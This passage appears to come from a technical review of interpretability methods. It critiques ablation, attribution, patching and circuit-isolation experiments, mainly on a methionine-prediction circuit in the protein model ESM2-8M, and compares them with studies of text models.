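Attribution can still be right about suppression, as in the Sudoku model. In Sudoku, each digit may appear only once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Several heads in the model's middle layers each attend mainly to one region of the grid, such as a box or a band of three rows. According to direct logit attribution, a head that covers a column lowers a digit's logit for all of the column's cells when the digit is already there, and raises it when the digit is absent.

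If the heads suppress illegal moves, removing one should make illegal moves in its region more likely. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three such heads, one at a time, by replacing each head's output with its average over 1,280 puzzles. As a control, they measured illegal moves in another region of the same type, which the head doesn't specialise in.

| Head | Its region | Change in illegal moves' logits there | Change in the control region |
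|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The ablation shows that each head lowers the logits of illegal moves overall, but it might do so by changing the input to a later component. The attribution shows that the heads' direct contributions also lower those logits. Together, the two results make a good case that the heads suppress illegal moves directly. The methods agree on which heads lower the logits, but Kniazev and Fijalkow did not compare the sizes of the two effects, and they ablated only three heads.

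### When ablation changes little

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and found heads with large logit contributions that the models did not seem to need. The researchers hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that required understanding the fact, so copying a word from it wasn't enough.

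One study scored each attention head by how much it added to the answer's logit from the passage containing the fact, minus what it added from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Ablating the heads with the most negative scores, whose contributions were just as large in absolute terms, left the answers about as good as before, as did ablating random heads.

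This suggests that a head can contribute a lot to the answer's logit without being important to the answer, though some details of the method weaken the evidence. Gema and colleagues' ablation replaces only the head's query with an average one. The head still reads from the text and writes to the residual stream, so it could keep adding much the same thing if its output depends little on the query. They also measure the effect by the wording of the answer, which can stay the same while the logit gap shrinks. Later components may also have compensated for the change.

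A negative score is also ambiguous because the score is a difference. It can mean that a head supports the answer from elsewhere in the text, as Gema and colleagues interpret it, or that the head reads the fact and writes against the answer. A head that adds 3 from elsewhere and nothing from the fact scores −3. A suppressor that subtracts 3 when reading the fact and adds nothing otherwise would also score −3.

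Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching in two of the models. The two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B. The researchers conclude that their high-scoring heads matter as a group, but that an individual head may not be essential.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) saw a similar gap in a model that detects prompt injection, text written to hijack a chatbot. They ablated the six heads that contributed most to its decision according to a projection onto the logits. The model's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.009 to 0.015. They suspect that other heads compensate. They also note that projecting the outputs of intermediate layers onto the logits is unreliable, so some of the six may have been poor choices.

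### Heads that look right but don't matter

Attention patterns are easier to inspect than logit contributions, but they are even less informative about what a head writes. In an example from Gema and colleagues, one head gives the relevant phrase an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the answer's logit, while another gives the phrase a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how often heads with the expected attention pattern matter for the task. The study covered four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters. For every task, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. Xu repeated the random draw ten times.

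One task was the kind used on GPT-2 Small, in which "John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Earlier work on that model had found name movers, heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Pythia 1B has heads that look like them. One attended to the right name about twenty times as strongly as to the other, the sharpest such pattern in any of the three models. Yet ablating the top five raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, from 90.4%. Ablating random heads raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the gain may be noise. The result still shows that Pythia does not depend on these five heads in the way their attention suggests. Ablating heads that attend to the previous token, by contrast, cut accuracy by 82 points.

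Xu sorts such results into five categories. Specificity here means the size of the effect divided by the average effect of the random heads.

| Category | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest effect for that model and task, with specificity of at least 3 |
| Secondary cause | Usually at least 10 points, with specificity of at least 3, but another set of heads has a larger effect |
| Correlate | Little or no effect, although the heads show the expected attention pattern; the answer is already present by that layer |
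| Interferer | Ablation improves performance, and ablating the heads one at a time confirms it |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of the random heads, with specificity of at most 2 |

Xu applies the thresholds less strictly than their stated values suggest. Xu lists OLMo's name movers as a partial secondary cause even though their specificity is 1.8, below the stated minimum. Ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads improved accuracy on the name task by 26 points, but Xu classifies this result as a null because no individual head accounted for it. Pythia's name movers are classified as correlates, though on these numbers they could almost as well be nulls.

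"Correlate" may also understate the name movers' role. Pythia gained 7 points when they alone were ablated. It lost 33 when only another set of five heads was ablated, which attend to the wrong name and are supposed to suppress it. If the two effects simply added, ablating both sets would produce a loss of 26 points, but Pythia lost 53 and ended up preferring the wrong name. By the four-condition test, the name movers matter more once the other heads are gone. Xu concludes that Pythia has a redundant pathway for the task.

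The interferers are the closest thing in the study to competing circuits. In the clearest case, the model reads that two people live in different cities and must then complete a sentence about where one of them lives. Xu picked the five heads in Pythia with the strongest attention to the right city. Ablating all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, while ablating random heads lowered it by 7.6 points. Ablating any one of the five alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

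Four of the five heads attended mainly to the first token. Xu thinks their output from that token competed with the information about cities. When Xu excluded all heads of this type and selected again, removing the new set lowered Pythia's score by 16 points, as one would expect if those heads help. The same filter failed in OLMo, where all five selected heads attended mainly to the first token, but only one interfered, three helped and one made almost no difference. Xu therefore recommends ablating heads individually, and acknowledges that the interferer category is based on a single clear case.

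Even that case doesn't show how the heads interfere. Pythia ranked the right city above the wrong one on 73% of prompts but was accurate on only 49%, so its top prediction was often neither city. The five heads might have been raising some unrelated word, which would be outvoting, or lowering the right city directly. Ablating them widened the gap between the two cities by 1.04, which is compatible with either explanation. Separate logits for the right city and the words that beat it would help distinguish the two.

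A head can attend to the first token without being an interferer. In ESM2-8M, L6H8 attends almost exclusively to BOS when the first residue is masked, and it is the head that writes methionine.

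## Finding the circuit that carries the prior

Xu's name movers had the expected attention pattern but hardly mattered, so L6H8's attention to BOS is only a reason to test the head. Jedryszek and Crook tested it by ablation, starting with whole layers and narrowing to one head and one connection. They then looked for the components that L6H8 depends on and for the part of its input that changes when the mask moves away from the first position.

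### From twelve modules to one head

Each of the six layers has two modules, its attention heads and its MLP. With the first residue masked, Jedryszek and Crook set the output of each of the twelve modules at that position to zero, one module at a time, and checked whether methionine still ranked first. Only removing the attention output in layer 6 had a widespread effect, after which methionine no longer ranked first in 91% of sequences.

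Starting with modules takes twelve ablations per sequence, versus 120 for single heads, but it can hide opposing effects. If one head in layer 3 raised methionine's logit by 2 and another lowered it by 2, zeroing the module would leave the logit unchanged, and an experimenter would have no reason to look at either head. The test also can't find competitors, because methionine already ranks first at this position.

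Within layer 6, zeroing L6H8 alone dropped methionine from first place in about 65% of sequences. No other single head had much effect, although in a few proteins, such as the enzyme RNase A, zeroing head 6 or head 7 also dropped methionine from first place. In roughly a quarter of the sequences, methionine stayed first when L6H8 was zeroed but not when the whole module was. Other heads in the layer presumably support methionine too, each too weakly to matter by itself, though zeroing twenty heads at once may also do more general damage.

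L6H8's contribution to methionine's logit appears to come almost entirely from its attention to BOS. Jedryszek and Crook cut only that attention and left the rest of the head working. In each sequence, methionine's logit fell by almost exactly as much as when they removed the whole head. If the head had also raised the logit by attending to the residues, cutting only its attention to BOS would have lowered the logit less than removing the head did.

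They also compared L6H8's output with the gradient of methionine's logit with respect to the final residual vector, which is the direction in which a small push raises that logit fastest. The cosine was about 0.37, higher than for any other head in the layer or any other amino acid. Residual vectors in this model have 320 dimensions, and two random directions in that space usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. The match is therefore well above chance but partial, since only about 14% of the output's squared length lies along the methionine direction.

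### Choosing where to ablate

A component produces an output at every position in the sequence, so the experimenter has to decide where to remove it. In mask-only ablation, Jedryszek and Crook zeroed a component's output at the masked position and let the component work normally elsewhere. In all-positions ablation, they zeroed its output at every token, including BOS.

The two ablation scopes produced different circuits. Mask-only ablation identified two attention heads, L1H8 in the first layer and L6H8 in the last. Under all-positions ablation, the most common minimal set was the MLPs of layers 1, 2 and 4 together with layer 6's attention.

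The MLPs' role shows up only when they are ablated at every position, because L6H8 uses a key and a value that the MLPs help compute at BOS. Mask-only ablation leaves BOS unchanged, so the head still receives both. Zeroing the same MLPs everywhere changes the BOS vector, and the circuit fails. An experimenter who used only mask-only ablation would have concluded that the MLPs play no part in the prediction.

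Using the wide scope alone would have missed L1H8, because the most common set leaves out layer 1's attention. That set has no attention below layer 6, and MLPs transform each position separately, so the masked token reaches layer 6 as the same vector wherever it is in the protein. Only layer 6's rotation can then distinguish one position from another, which may partly explain why the isolated circuit also predicts methionine at many internal positions.

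Jedryszek and Crook next varied where the MLPs in their minimal circuit remained active:

| Where the core MLPs are active | Methionine ranks first | Average methionine logit |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 100% | 6.42 |
| BOS and the masked position | 100% | 5.64 |
| BOS only | 0% | −2.14 |
| The masked position only | 0% | −1.28 |
| Nowhere | 0% | −2.02 |

The MLPs are needed at both BOS and the masked position. Compared with having no MLPs, restoring them only at BOS lowers methionine's logit by 0.12 and restoring them only at the masked position raises it by 0.74, but restoring them at both raises it by 7.66. The two positions work as an AND gate because the MLPs build the key and value at BOS and the query at the masked position, and the key is only useful if the query matches it.

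Another test seems to contradict this. Jedryszek and Crook kept the MLPs of layers 1, 2 and 4 only at BOS, kept the attention of layers 1 and 6 at the masked position, and zeroed everything else. Methionine ranked first in 80.4% of sequences, although the table gives 0% for MLPs at BOS only. The 100% and the 80.4% come from tests of different circuits. The 80.4% test explicitly keeps layer 1's attention at the mask, which may write enough into the masked token to form a usable query without the MLPs there. The claim that the MLPs must work at the mask therefore holds only for the circuit in the table.

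Most automated methods for finding circuits would not make these distinctions, because they give each connection a single score for all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two resulting errors. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can score near zero, and a connection with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. They measured both errors on the name task in GPT-2 Small. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, whereas applying the same scoring method to different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%.

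Haklay and colleagues therefore score each connection separately at each position. When GPT-2 Small was tested on completing a year, their circuits matched the full model about as well as the pooled circuits did, and they used orders of magnitude fewer connections. A pooled search of ESM2-8M would be prone to the second error, because the methionine circuit needs its MLPs at only two positions and a protein may have hundreds of positions.

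### The greedy search and its order

To find the minimal sets, Jedryszek and Crook ran the same elimination procedure on each sequence:

1. Zero each remaining component in turn and measure how far methionine's logit falls.
2. Permanently remove the component whose loss costs the least.
3. Repeat until methionine no longer ranks first, and keep the components that were still needed.

They then counted how often each component survived across the sequences. The procedure is greedy: it takes the least damaging step each time and never reverses an earlier one.

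A greedy search can miss the smallest circuit when components duplicate each other. Suppose head D can support methionine by itself, and heads E and F can do so only together. If removing D lowers the score by 0.1 and removing E or F lowers it by 0.2, the search removes D first. It then can't remove E or F, so it returns two heads when D alone would have been enough. In another protein the two values might be reversed, and the search would remove E and F and return D. A difference of 0.1 can therefore produce circuits with no heads in common, even though both proteins use the same three heads in the same way.

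The best-known automated method, ACDC, has a similar weakness. It works backwards from the output through the network's components and cuts every connection whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that the order in which ACDC visits the components feeding into each one significantly affects how well it identifies circuits. One remedy is to try several orders, as *LAWFUL* (2026) does by pruning each circuit in eight random orders and keeping the smallest result. This still guarantees only that no single newly added component can be removed.

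Jedryszek and Crook fix the order by effect size, which makes their result reproducible, but they don't report what other orders would give. They could have avoided this problem for the twelve modules by testing all 4,096 possible subsets. Doing so on 63 sequences would take about 258,000 runs, which is practical for a model with 8 million parameters. It would show whether any sequence has a smaller circuit, or several equally small ones. An exhaustive search over 120 heads isn't feasible.

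Ranking components by their effect on methionine's own logit also affects which ones the search keeps. Removing a component that adds 5 to alanine's logit and nothing to methionine's leaves methionine's logit unchanged, so the search removes it early. It removes components that lower methionine's logit even earlier. By the time the search stops, it has probably removed many of the components that favor other amino acids or suppress methionine. The remaining components are enough to rank methionine first without that competition, but they may not be enough in the intact model. The minimal set therefore shows where the methionine signal comes from better than it explains why methionine ranks first.

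Combining circuits from many sequences requires a rule for choosing which components to keep. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keeps those that appear in at least a chosen share of 1,000 circuits, each found on one input. Such a rule can go wrong when components substitute for each other. If half the circuits contain only D and the other half contain only E and F, a 60% threshold keeps nothing and a 40% threshold keeps all three. Jedryszek and Crook report how often each component was necessary and also the most common complete set. Reporting the complete set is safer because at least some sequences produced it.

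### How L1H8 affects L6H8

L6H8 and BOS are present in every run, but methionine ranks first only when the mask is at the first position. This is partly because L6H8 depends on L1H8. Methionine ranked first in 50% of sequences with L1H8 alone, 5% with L6H8 alone, and all of them with both heads working together, as in the intact model. When Jedryszek and Crook added the two heads' outputs outside the network, so that L1H8's output could not influence L6H8, methionine ranked first in only 15%.

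The 15% is the most useful of these figures because it measures the combined effect of the two outputs when they are simply added. Joint operation reached 100%, so most of L1H8's effect must come from changing what later components do.

The likely route is L6H8's query, which depends on whatever L1H8 wrote at the masked position. Ignoring normalisation and rotation, the match score with BOS has a term that depends on both heads:

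$$q \cdot k_{\text{BOS}} = (W_Q\, x_{\text{rest}}) \cdot k_{\text{BOS}} + (W_Q\, h_{\text{L1H8}}) \cdot k_{\text{BOS}}$$

Here $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces L6H8's query, $h_{\text{L1H8}}$ is the output of L1H8, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else in the residual stream at the mask. Without the second term, L6H8 attends less to BOS and writes less towards methionine. Researchers call this use of one head's output in a later head's query "query composition". The methods section of *Retrieval and competition* doesn't describe this experiment, so it is unclear which other components were running when each head worked "alone". That matters most for L1H8, whose 50% must depend on later components.

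### Copying activations between positions

Ablation identified the components but did not explain why they respond to the first position. To find out why, Jedryszek and Crook patched activations from the first-position run into the internal-position run.

They first copied the BOS activations, because ESM2 attends in both directions and the BOS vector could therefore encode where the mask was. This did not bring methionine back. At every layer, the logit gap stayed close to its internal value of −2.10, so L6H8 seems to read much the same key and value from BOS wherever the mask is.

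Copying the attention output at the mask in layer 6 had the opposite result and raised the gap to its first-position value of 3.73. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that the positional information lies entirely in the query. This copy alone can't show that, because the heads produce the attention output from their queries, keys and values together. The conclusion also depends on the failure of the BOS copy and on a more selective experiment that copied only L6H8's query.

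The query has two ingredients: its content, which depends on what earlier components wrote into the masked token, and the rotation that RoPE applies to it. Jedryszek and Crook copied them separately and together. The gaps below follow from the changes they report:

| L6H8's query at an internal position | Methionine ranks first | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | −2.10 |
| First-position rotation only | 1% | −1.79 |
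| First-position content only | 34% | −0.67 |
| First-position content and rotation | 93% | 1.99 |

The content alone improves the gap by 1.43 and the rotation alone by 0.31, but the two together improve it by 4.09. The interaction accounts for 2.35 of that, more than half. In a second set of figures from the same study, the rotation alone improves the gap by only 0.09, which would make the interaction slightly larger. In both sets, the rotation does very little unless the query's content is right.

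The full query recovers about 70% of the difference between the internal and first-position gaps, while the copied attention output, which includes the other nineteen heads in layer 6, recovers all of it. Since the BOS key and value barely change, most of the remaining 30% probably comes from those heads. This agrees with the ablation results, in which some sequences kept methionine without L6H8 but lost it without the layer.

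### Where the query gets its position

The query's content has to get positional information from earlier layers, and RoPE is the only source of that information in this model. Jedryszek and Crook ran a second greedy search, separate from the elimination search, to find the heads responsible. They left the mask at an internal position but gave individual heads the rotations they would have had with the mask at the first position, adding the head that helped most at each step.

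Changing L5H9 alone brought methionine to the top in 6% of cases. Adding L1H8 raised this to 21%, then L4H3 to 41%, L5H17 to 59% and L5H2 to 72%. The next seven heads together added less than 8 points, for a total of 79%. Changing all 60 heads in layers 1, 4 and 5, along with layer 6, gave a rate of 89% and an average gap of 1.99, the same gap as copying L6H8's full query. The rotations in those layers therefore seem to account for nearly all the positional information in the query.

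Most of the twelve heads attend more to BOS when the mask is at the first position, and swapping only the rotations reproduces nearly all of that preference. Rotation explains only about 10% of L4H3's preference, though, so that head must respond mainly to something in the residual stream that Jedryszek and Crook haven't identified.

They also removed what every core head except L6H8 reads from BOS. With the mask at the first position, methionine still ranked first in 82.5% of sequences. At internal positions, swapping the rotations had made methionine rank first in 79% of cases, and the same removal cut this to 1.8%. The difference is probably due to redundancy. At the first position, every head has the right rotation, so heads outside the core group can also pass on positional information, whereas in the swap experiment only the chosen heads have the right rotation.

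Removing the BOS values from L6H8 as well reduced methionine's rate at the first position from 82.5% to 1.8%. Jedryszek and Crook attribute this drop to L6H8, but the 1.8% comes from removing BOS values in all the core heads at once. Removing L6H8 entirely had displaced methionine from first place in only about 65% of sequences, so the loss of its BOS values can't explain the whole drop.

### Length and direction of the query

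The attention score is a dot product, so it can fall because the query gets shorter or because it points away from the BOS key. The score is a sum over the eight pairs of numbers that RoPE rotates:

$$Q \cdot K = \sum_{f=0}^{7} \lVert Q^{(f)} \rVert \, \lVert K^{(f)} \rVert \cos\theta^{(f)}$$

Here $\theta^{(f)}$ is the angle between query and key in pair $f$. Rotation doesn't change a pair's length, so if the query is longer at the first position, earlier components must have written something different into the masked token. A longer query multiplies its scores with every key by the same factor, which sharpens the head's focus on the key that already matches best, but only a change in direction can change which key that is.

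Jedryszek and Crook compared the first position with an internal position ten residues later in the 57 sequences where methionine ranked first. The fastest pair accounted for the largest part of the difference. Its query length fell from 1.14 to 0.15, and its cosine with the BOS key from about 0.8 to near zero. On average, this pair added 6.08 to the score at the first position and almost nothing at the internal one.

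Either change alone could have removed most of that contribution, so it is hard to say how much of the fall each one caused. Shortening the query from 1.14 to 0.15 without turning it would reduce the contribution from 6.08 to about 0.8. Turning it to a right angle without shortening it would reduce the contribution to zero.

Jedryszek and Crook divide the credit between the query's length and its direction by changing the length while holding the direction fixed, then attributing the rest to direction. The split depends on which query they start from. Lengthening the internal query barely changes the contribution, because that query is at right angles to the key, so direction gets nearly all the credit. Shortening the first-position query removes about 87% of the contribution, so length gets most of the credit. They average the two calculations, which gives length and direction half each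 for the fastest pair. Over all eight pairs, the average assigns 39% to length and 61% to direction, but length's share ranges from 15% to 62% depending on the starting point, so the 39% is best read as the result of a convention for splitting the credit.

In three slower pairs, the query's length changed little, but its cosine with the BOS key changed sign. RoPE can't have caused this change in the slowest pair, which takes about 6,280 tokens to complete a turn and so rotates by less than one degree when the mask moves ten residues. The change must come from the content that earlier heads wrote. "Direction" in this decomposition therefore mixes the effect of layer 6's rotation with the effect of content, and only the patching experiment separates them.

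### Shifting and removing the rotation

Jedryszek and Crook tested the rotation by shifting L6H8's query as though the mask were up to fifty places further along, while leaving the keys unchanged. In lysozyme, with the first residue masked, methionine's logit gap rose and fell about every six tokens, which matches the period of the fastest-rotating pair. As a control, they shifted queries and keys by the same amount, and the result changed by less than 0.00002. This is good evidence that the relative rotation of query and key affects the prediction.

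The same shift had much less effect at internal positions. In insulin, with the mask at position 4 (counting the first residue as 0), other amino acids stayed ahead of methionine at every shift. In a test at position 11, shifting the query back to imitate the first position raised methionine's logit clearly but modestly. *Retrieval and competition* describes this as restoring methionine's prediction, but a rise in the logit isn't enough to support that claim. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the patching result, where the right rotation with the wrong content put methionine first in only 1% of cases.

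Removing the rotation altogether could lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that the circuit doesn't use rotation. When Jedryszek and Crook did this for the masked token in one layer at a time, methionine's logit fell, but methionine remained the top prediction. They explain that a missing rotation only takes away a helpful signal, while a wrong one misaligns the query. The effect may be so mild because removing the rotation at the first residue is the same as moving its query from input position 1 to position 0, where BOS is and the rotation is zero.

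### Whether other inputs would give another circuit

These results all come from one six-layer model, and Jedryszek and Crook leave open whether larger protein models use the same circuit. The main test set has only 63 sequences, and only 20 of them are real proteins. The necessary components varied from sequence to sequence, which could mean that the model has more than one way to produce methionine, or that some components are interchangeable and the greedy search kept different ones each time.

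Evidence from text models suggests that both happen. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in the name task and found that the circuits form clusters. The clusters mostly follow the order of the names in GPT-2 and the wording of the prompt in Pythia. Different circuits may still perform the same computation, so it is more informative to test whether a circuit found on one set of inputs works on another.

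*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another, using 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, the transfer worked in one direction only, and in 7 it failed in both. Position made a large difference in one task, where the model reads a list of objects in boxes and then names the object in a given box. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the full model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object.

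Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached a different result when they varied how common the words were. They ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models and extracted 75 circuits, three for each model and word-frequency band. Circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did circuits from repeated runs on the same band. In the largest model, on average only 39% of the connections found in either of two such runs appeared in both. Connections found for only one band helped nearly as much on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a difference in structure doesn't by itself show a difference in mechanism. They did not test whether circuits specialise by token position, where Rai and colleagues found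 their clearest failure.

Even a circuit that works perfectly may not be the only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a second circuit for the name task while penalising overlap with the first. Both circuits chose the right name every time with the rest of the network zeroed, and they shared 96 of 2,351 connections. Nobody has run such a search on ESM2-8M. Judging by the effect of zeroing it, L6H8 is probably hard to replace in most sequences. But methionine still ranked first without it in about a third of sequences, so the model must have some other source of support for methionine.

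Running each sequence's existing minimal set on all the other sequences would show which differences between the sets matter, without a new search method. If the sets are interchangeable, the search produced most of the variation. If sets from real proteins fail on random strings, or the reverse, the first-position preference has more than one mechanism, and a competitor that blocks one might leave another working.

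## Removing everything except the circuit

The minimal sets show which components can make methionine the top prediction when the mask is at the first position. To find out why methionine isn't also the top prediction further along the protein, Jedryszek and Crook ran one of these sets with the rest of the network switched off. They regard the result as their cleanest evidence that other circuits compete with the methionine circuit.

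### Running a circuit by itself

A list of components can't be run as a model on its own. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that each remaining component still takes input from the missing ones, so an experimenter testing a circuit in isolation has to decide what to supply instead.

Jedryszek and Crook replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with zeros, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses each component's average output over a dataset. The choice matters for studying competition because if a component suppresses methionine on every protein, using its average output preserves that suppression, while using zero removes it.

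The most common minimal set consists of the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 4 and the attention in layer 6. When the other eight modules were silenced, methionine ranked first at the first position in every sequence, as it does in the full model. It also ranked first at 41% of internal positions, compared with 0% in the full model.

Jedryszek and Crook infer that competing circuits normally keep methionine from ranking first at internal positions. They write that competition is "not inferred from correlational logit behaviour but demonstrated by manipulation". Silencing the eight modules is a manipulation, and it shows that something in them keeps methionine out of first place at many internal positions. But silencing all eight at once doesn't show how they do this.

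Two other runs make it less likely that an almost empty network predicts methionine whatever remains in it. Methionine never ranked first when layer 6's attention was the only active module, or when attention was active in layers 1 and 6 with no MLPs. Both runs masked the first residue, so they don't exclude a bias toward methionine at internal positions.

Researchers usually isolate a circuit to check that it reproduces the full model's behaviour, a property they call faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measures it as

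$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average of some measure of the behaviour, $C$ is the isolated circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The top-1 rate would be a poor choice of $m$ at internal positions, because the denominator is zero if the fully ablated network also never predicts methionine. The logit gap would avoid the problem.

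The methionine circuit isn't faithful at internal positions by any measure, because it often predicts methionine where the full model never does. The usual conclusion would be that the circuit lacks something important. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that a circuit can lack components that inhibit the behaviour. The missing components here could be competitors, but they could equally be ones that supply positional information.

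Jedryszek and Crook also report that the isolated circuit predicts methionine at the first position more strongly than the full model does. This is weak evidence of missing competitors, because isolated circuits can exceed the full model for other reasons. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one type of misleading sentence had a faithfulness of 3.48 in a small Pythia model, even though it included components that worked against the measured behaviour. A circuit for another type scored only 0.20. In ESM2-8M, some of the excess is likely because the greedy search tends to discard components that lower methionine's logit.

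### Rotation with and without the rest of the network

Jedryszek and Crook repeated the test after removing the rotary encoding, RoPE. The rates at internal positions were:

| | With RoPE | Without RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0% | 0% |
| Isolated circuit | 41% | 100% |

At the first position, all four rates were 100%. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that competing circuits prevent the full model from predicting methionine at internal positions, with or without rotation. Once those circuits are removed, they argue, only rotation can prevent that prediction.

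The table has the same two-by-two form as the test for redundant safeguards, with the rest of the network and the rotation as the two things removed. The interaction is

$$I = 100 - 41 - 0 + 0 = 59 \text{ percentage points}$$

Rotation appears to matter far more when the rest of the network is missing, but the top-1 rates may exaggerate the difference. Methionine's rate in the full model is zero both with and without rotation, so removing rotation could have brought methionine much closer to first place without changing the rate.

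Five invented proteins show how large the distortion can be. Removing the rest of the network always raises methionine's logit gap by 2, and removing rotation always raises it by 1:

| Protein | Intact | Rotation removed | Rest of network removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.9 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −1.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
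| 5 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Methionine first | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The average intact gap is −2.10, the same as in ESM2-8M, and the rates nearly match the real ones. The interaction is 60 points in the rates but zero in the gaps. The published rates are therefore compatible with two effects that add. Whether the effects do add depends on the average gap in all four conditions.

Psychologists have encountered the same problem with scores near the top of a scale. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reviews experiments on people's tendency to miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Some experiments had found that a harder first target made this effect larger, but in all of those, scores converged near the 100% limit. The experiments without this ceiling found no effect of difficulty on its size.

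The first-position rates have this ceiling too. The full model's rate is 100%, so the table must leave out the six repetitive sequences, where another amino acid is known to outrank methionine at the first position. Running the isolated circuit on those sequences would be a useful test. If the silenced modules contain whatever raises alanine or glycine, methionine should rank first.

If "without RoPE" means that every rotation is removed, the network processes the protein as an unordered collection of tokens. Masking the first residue then gives almost the same input as masking the tenth, since both contain the special tokens, a mask, and all the residues except one. An isolated circuit that always predicts methionine in the first case should nearly always predict it in the second. Its 100% rate at internal positions is therefore largely a consequence of the architecture and adds little evidence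 about competition.

The full model couldn't detect token order either if it had no rotation at all. Yet without RoPE its rate was 100% at the first position and 0% at internal ones, so some rotation must have remained. Jedryszek and Crook remove rotation at chosen layers and token positions, but they don't say which ones they chose for this table. Most likely, the full model's earlier layers could still carry positional information to the masked token, while the isolated circuit had no source of it. The two "without RoPE" figures would then come from different interventions, and the 59 points would not measure a single interaction even if the floor were not a problem.

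### What isolation does to the query

Silencing the other modules removes possible competitors, but it also removes all attention before layer 6, so the content of L6H8's query is the same wherever the mask is. In the full model, the content varies with the mask's position. According to the caption of Jedryszek and Crook's circuit diagram, heads in earlier layers move other information into the masked token at internal positions, which prevents the right query from forming. Isolating the circuit also removes this upstream gating.

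The query-patching experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it changed only L6H8's query and left every competitor in place. Its rates resemble those from the isolation test:

| What changes at internal positions | Query-patching test | Isolation test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Rotation | 1% | 0% |
| Content of the query | 34% | 41% |
| Both | 93% | 100% |

In the query-patching test, the new content and rotation came from a run with the first residue masked. In the isolation test, Jedryszek and Crook changed the content by silencing the other modules and changed the rotation by removing it. The interaction was 58 points in the query-patching test and 59 points in the isolation test.

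Jedryszek and Crook don't make this comparison, and it is only approximate. The isolated circuit builds its query from MLPs alone, so the query's content differs from the content they copied. Removing rotation also differs from supplying the first position's rotation, and the rates could hide large differences in the logit gaps. Still, nearly the whole pattern appears even when no competitor is removed. The isolation result alone therefore can't demonstrate competition, and the full model's failure to predict methionine at internal positions must depend at least partly on gating.

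Competition could still contribute. If gating leaves methionine with a weak signal, modest support for another amino acid is enough to exceed it, and stronger support would widen the gap. The 7% of cases where methionine lost even with the restored query are a promising place to look for strong competitors, but they aren't conclusive, because the other nineteen heads in layer 6 kept their internal-position queries and may have given methionine less support than usual.

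Direct suppression also remains possible. The published logits for the isolated circuit come only from the first position, and we can't tell from the rate at internal positions whether methionine's logit rose or the logits of competing tokens fell.

*Retrieval and competition* seems to give two accounts of the mechanism. It says that the model produces its output through competition "rather than explicit gating", but it also describes RoPE as a gate on the methionine circuit. The accounts are easier to reconcile if they apply to different positions. The competition account comes from experiments with the mask at the first position, where the query is right and the signal is strong, while the gating account concerns internal positions, where the query is wrong.

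### Transplanting the methionine signal into repeats

Outvoting has better support at the first position, where methionine's logit stayed level in the alanine experiments. Jedryszek and Crook cite their injection test as further support. They injected L6H8's activations from sequences where methionine was the top prediction into chains of alanine, aspartate, glycine, lysine, leucine or proline, but this didn't restore the methionine prediction.

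They describe the transplant as artificially strengthening the methionine circuit's output, and conclude that competition, not the circuit's strength, determines the result. But it is doubtful that the transplant strengthened anything. If the methionine signal is roughly constant at the first position, as they argue, L6H8 was already writing at its usual strength in the repeats, so replacing its output with another normal one should change little.

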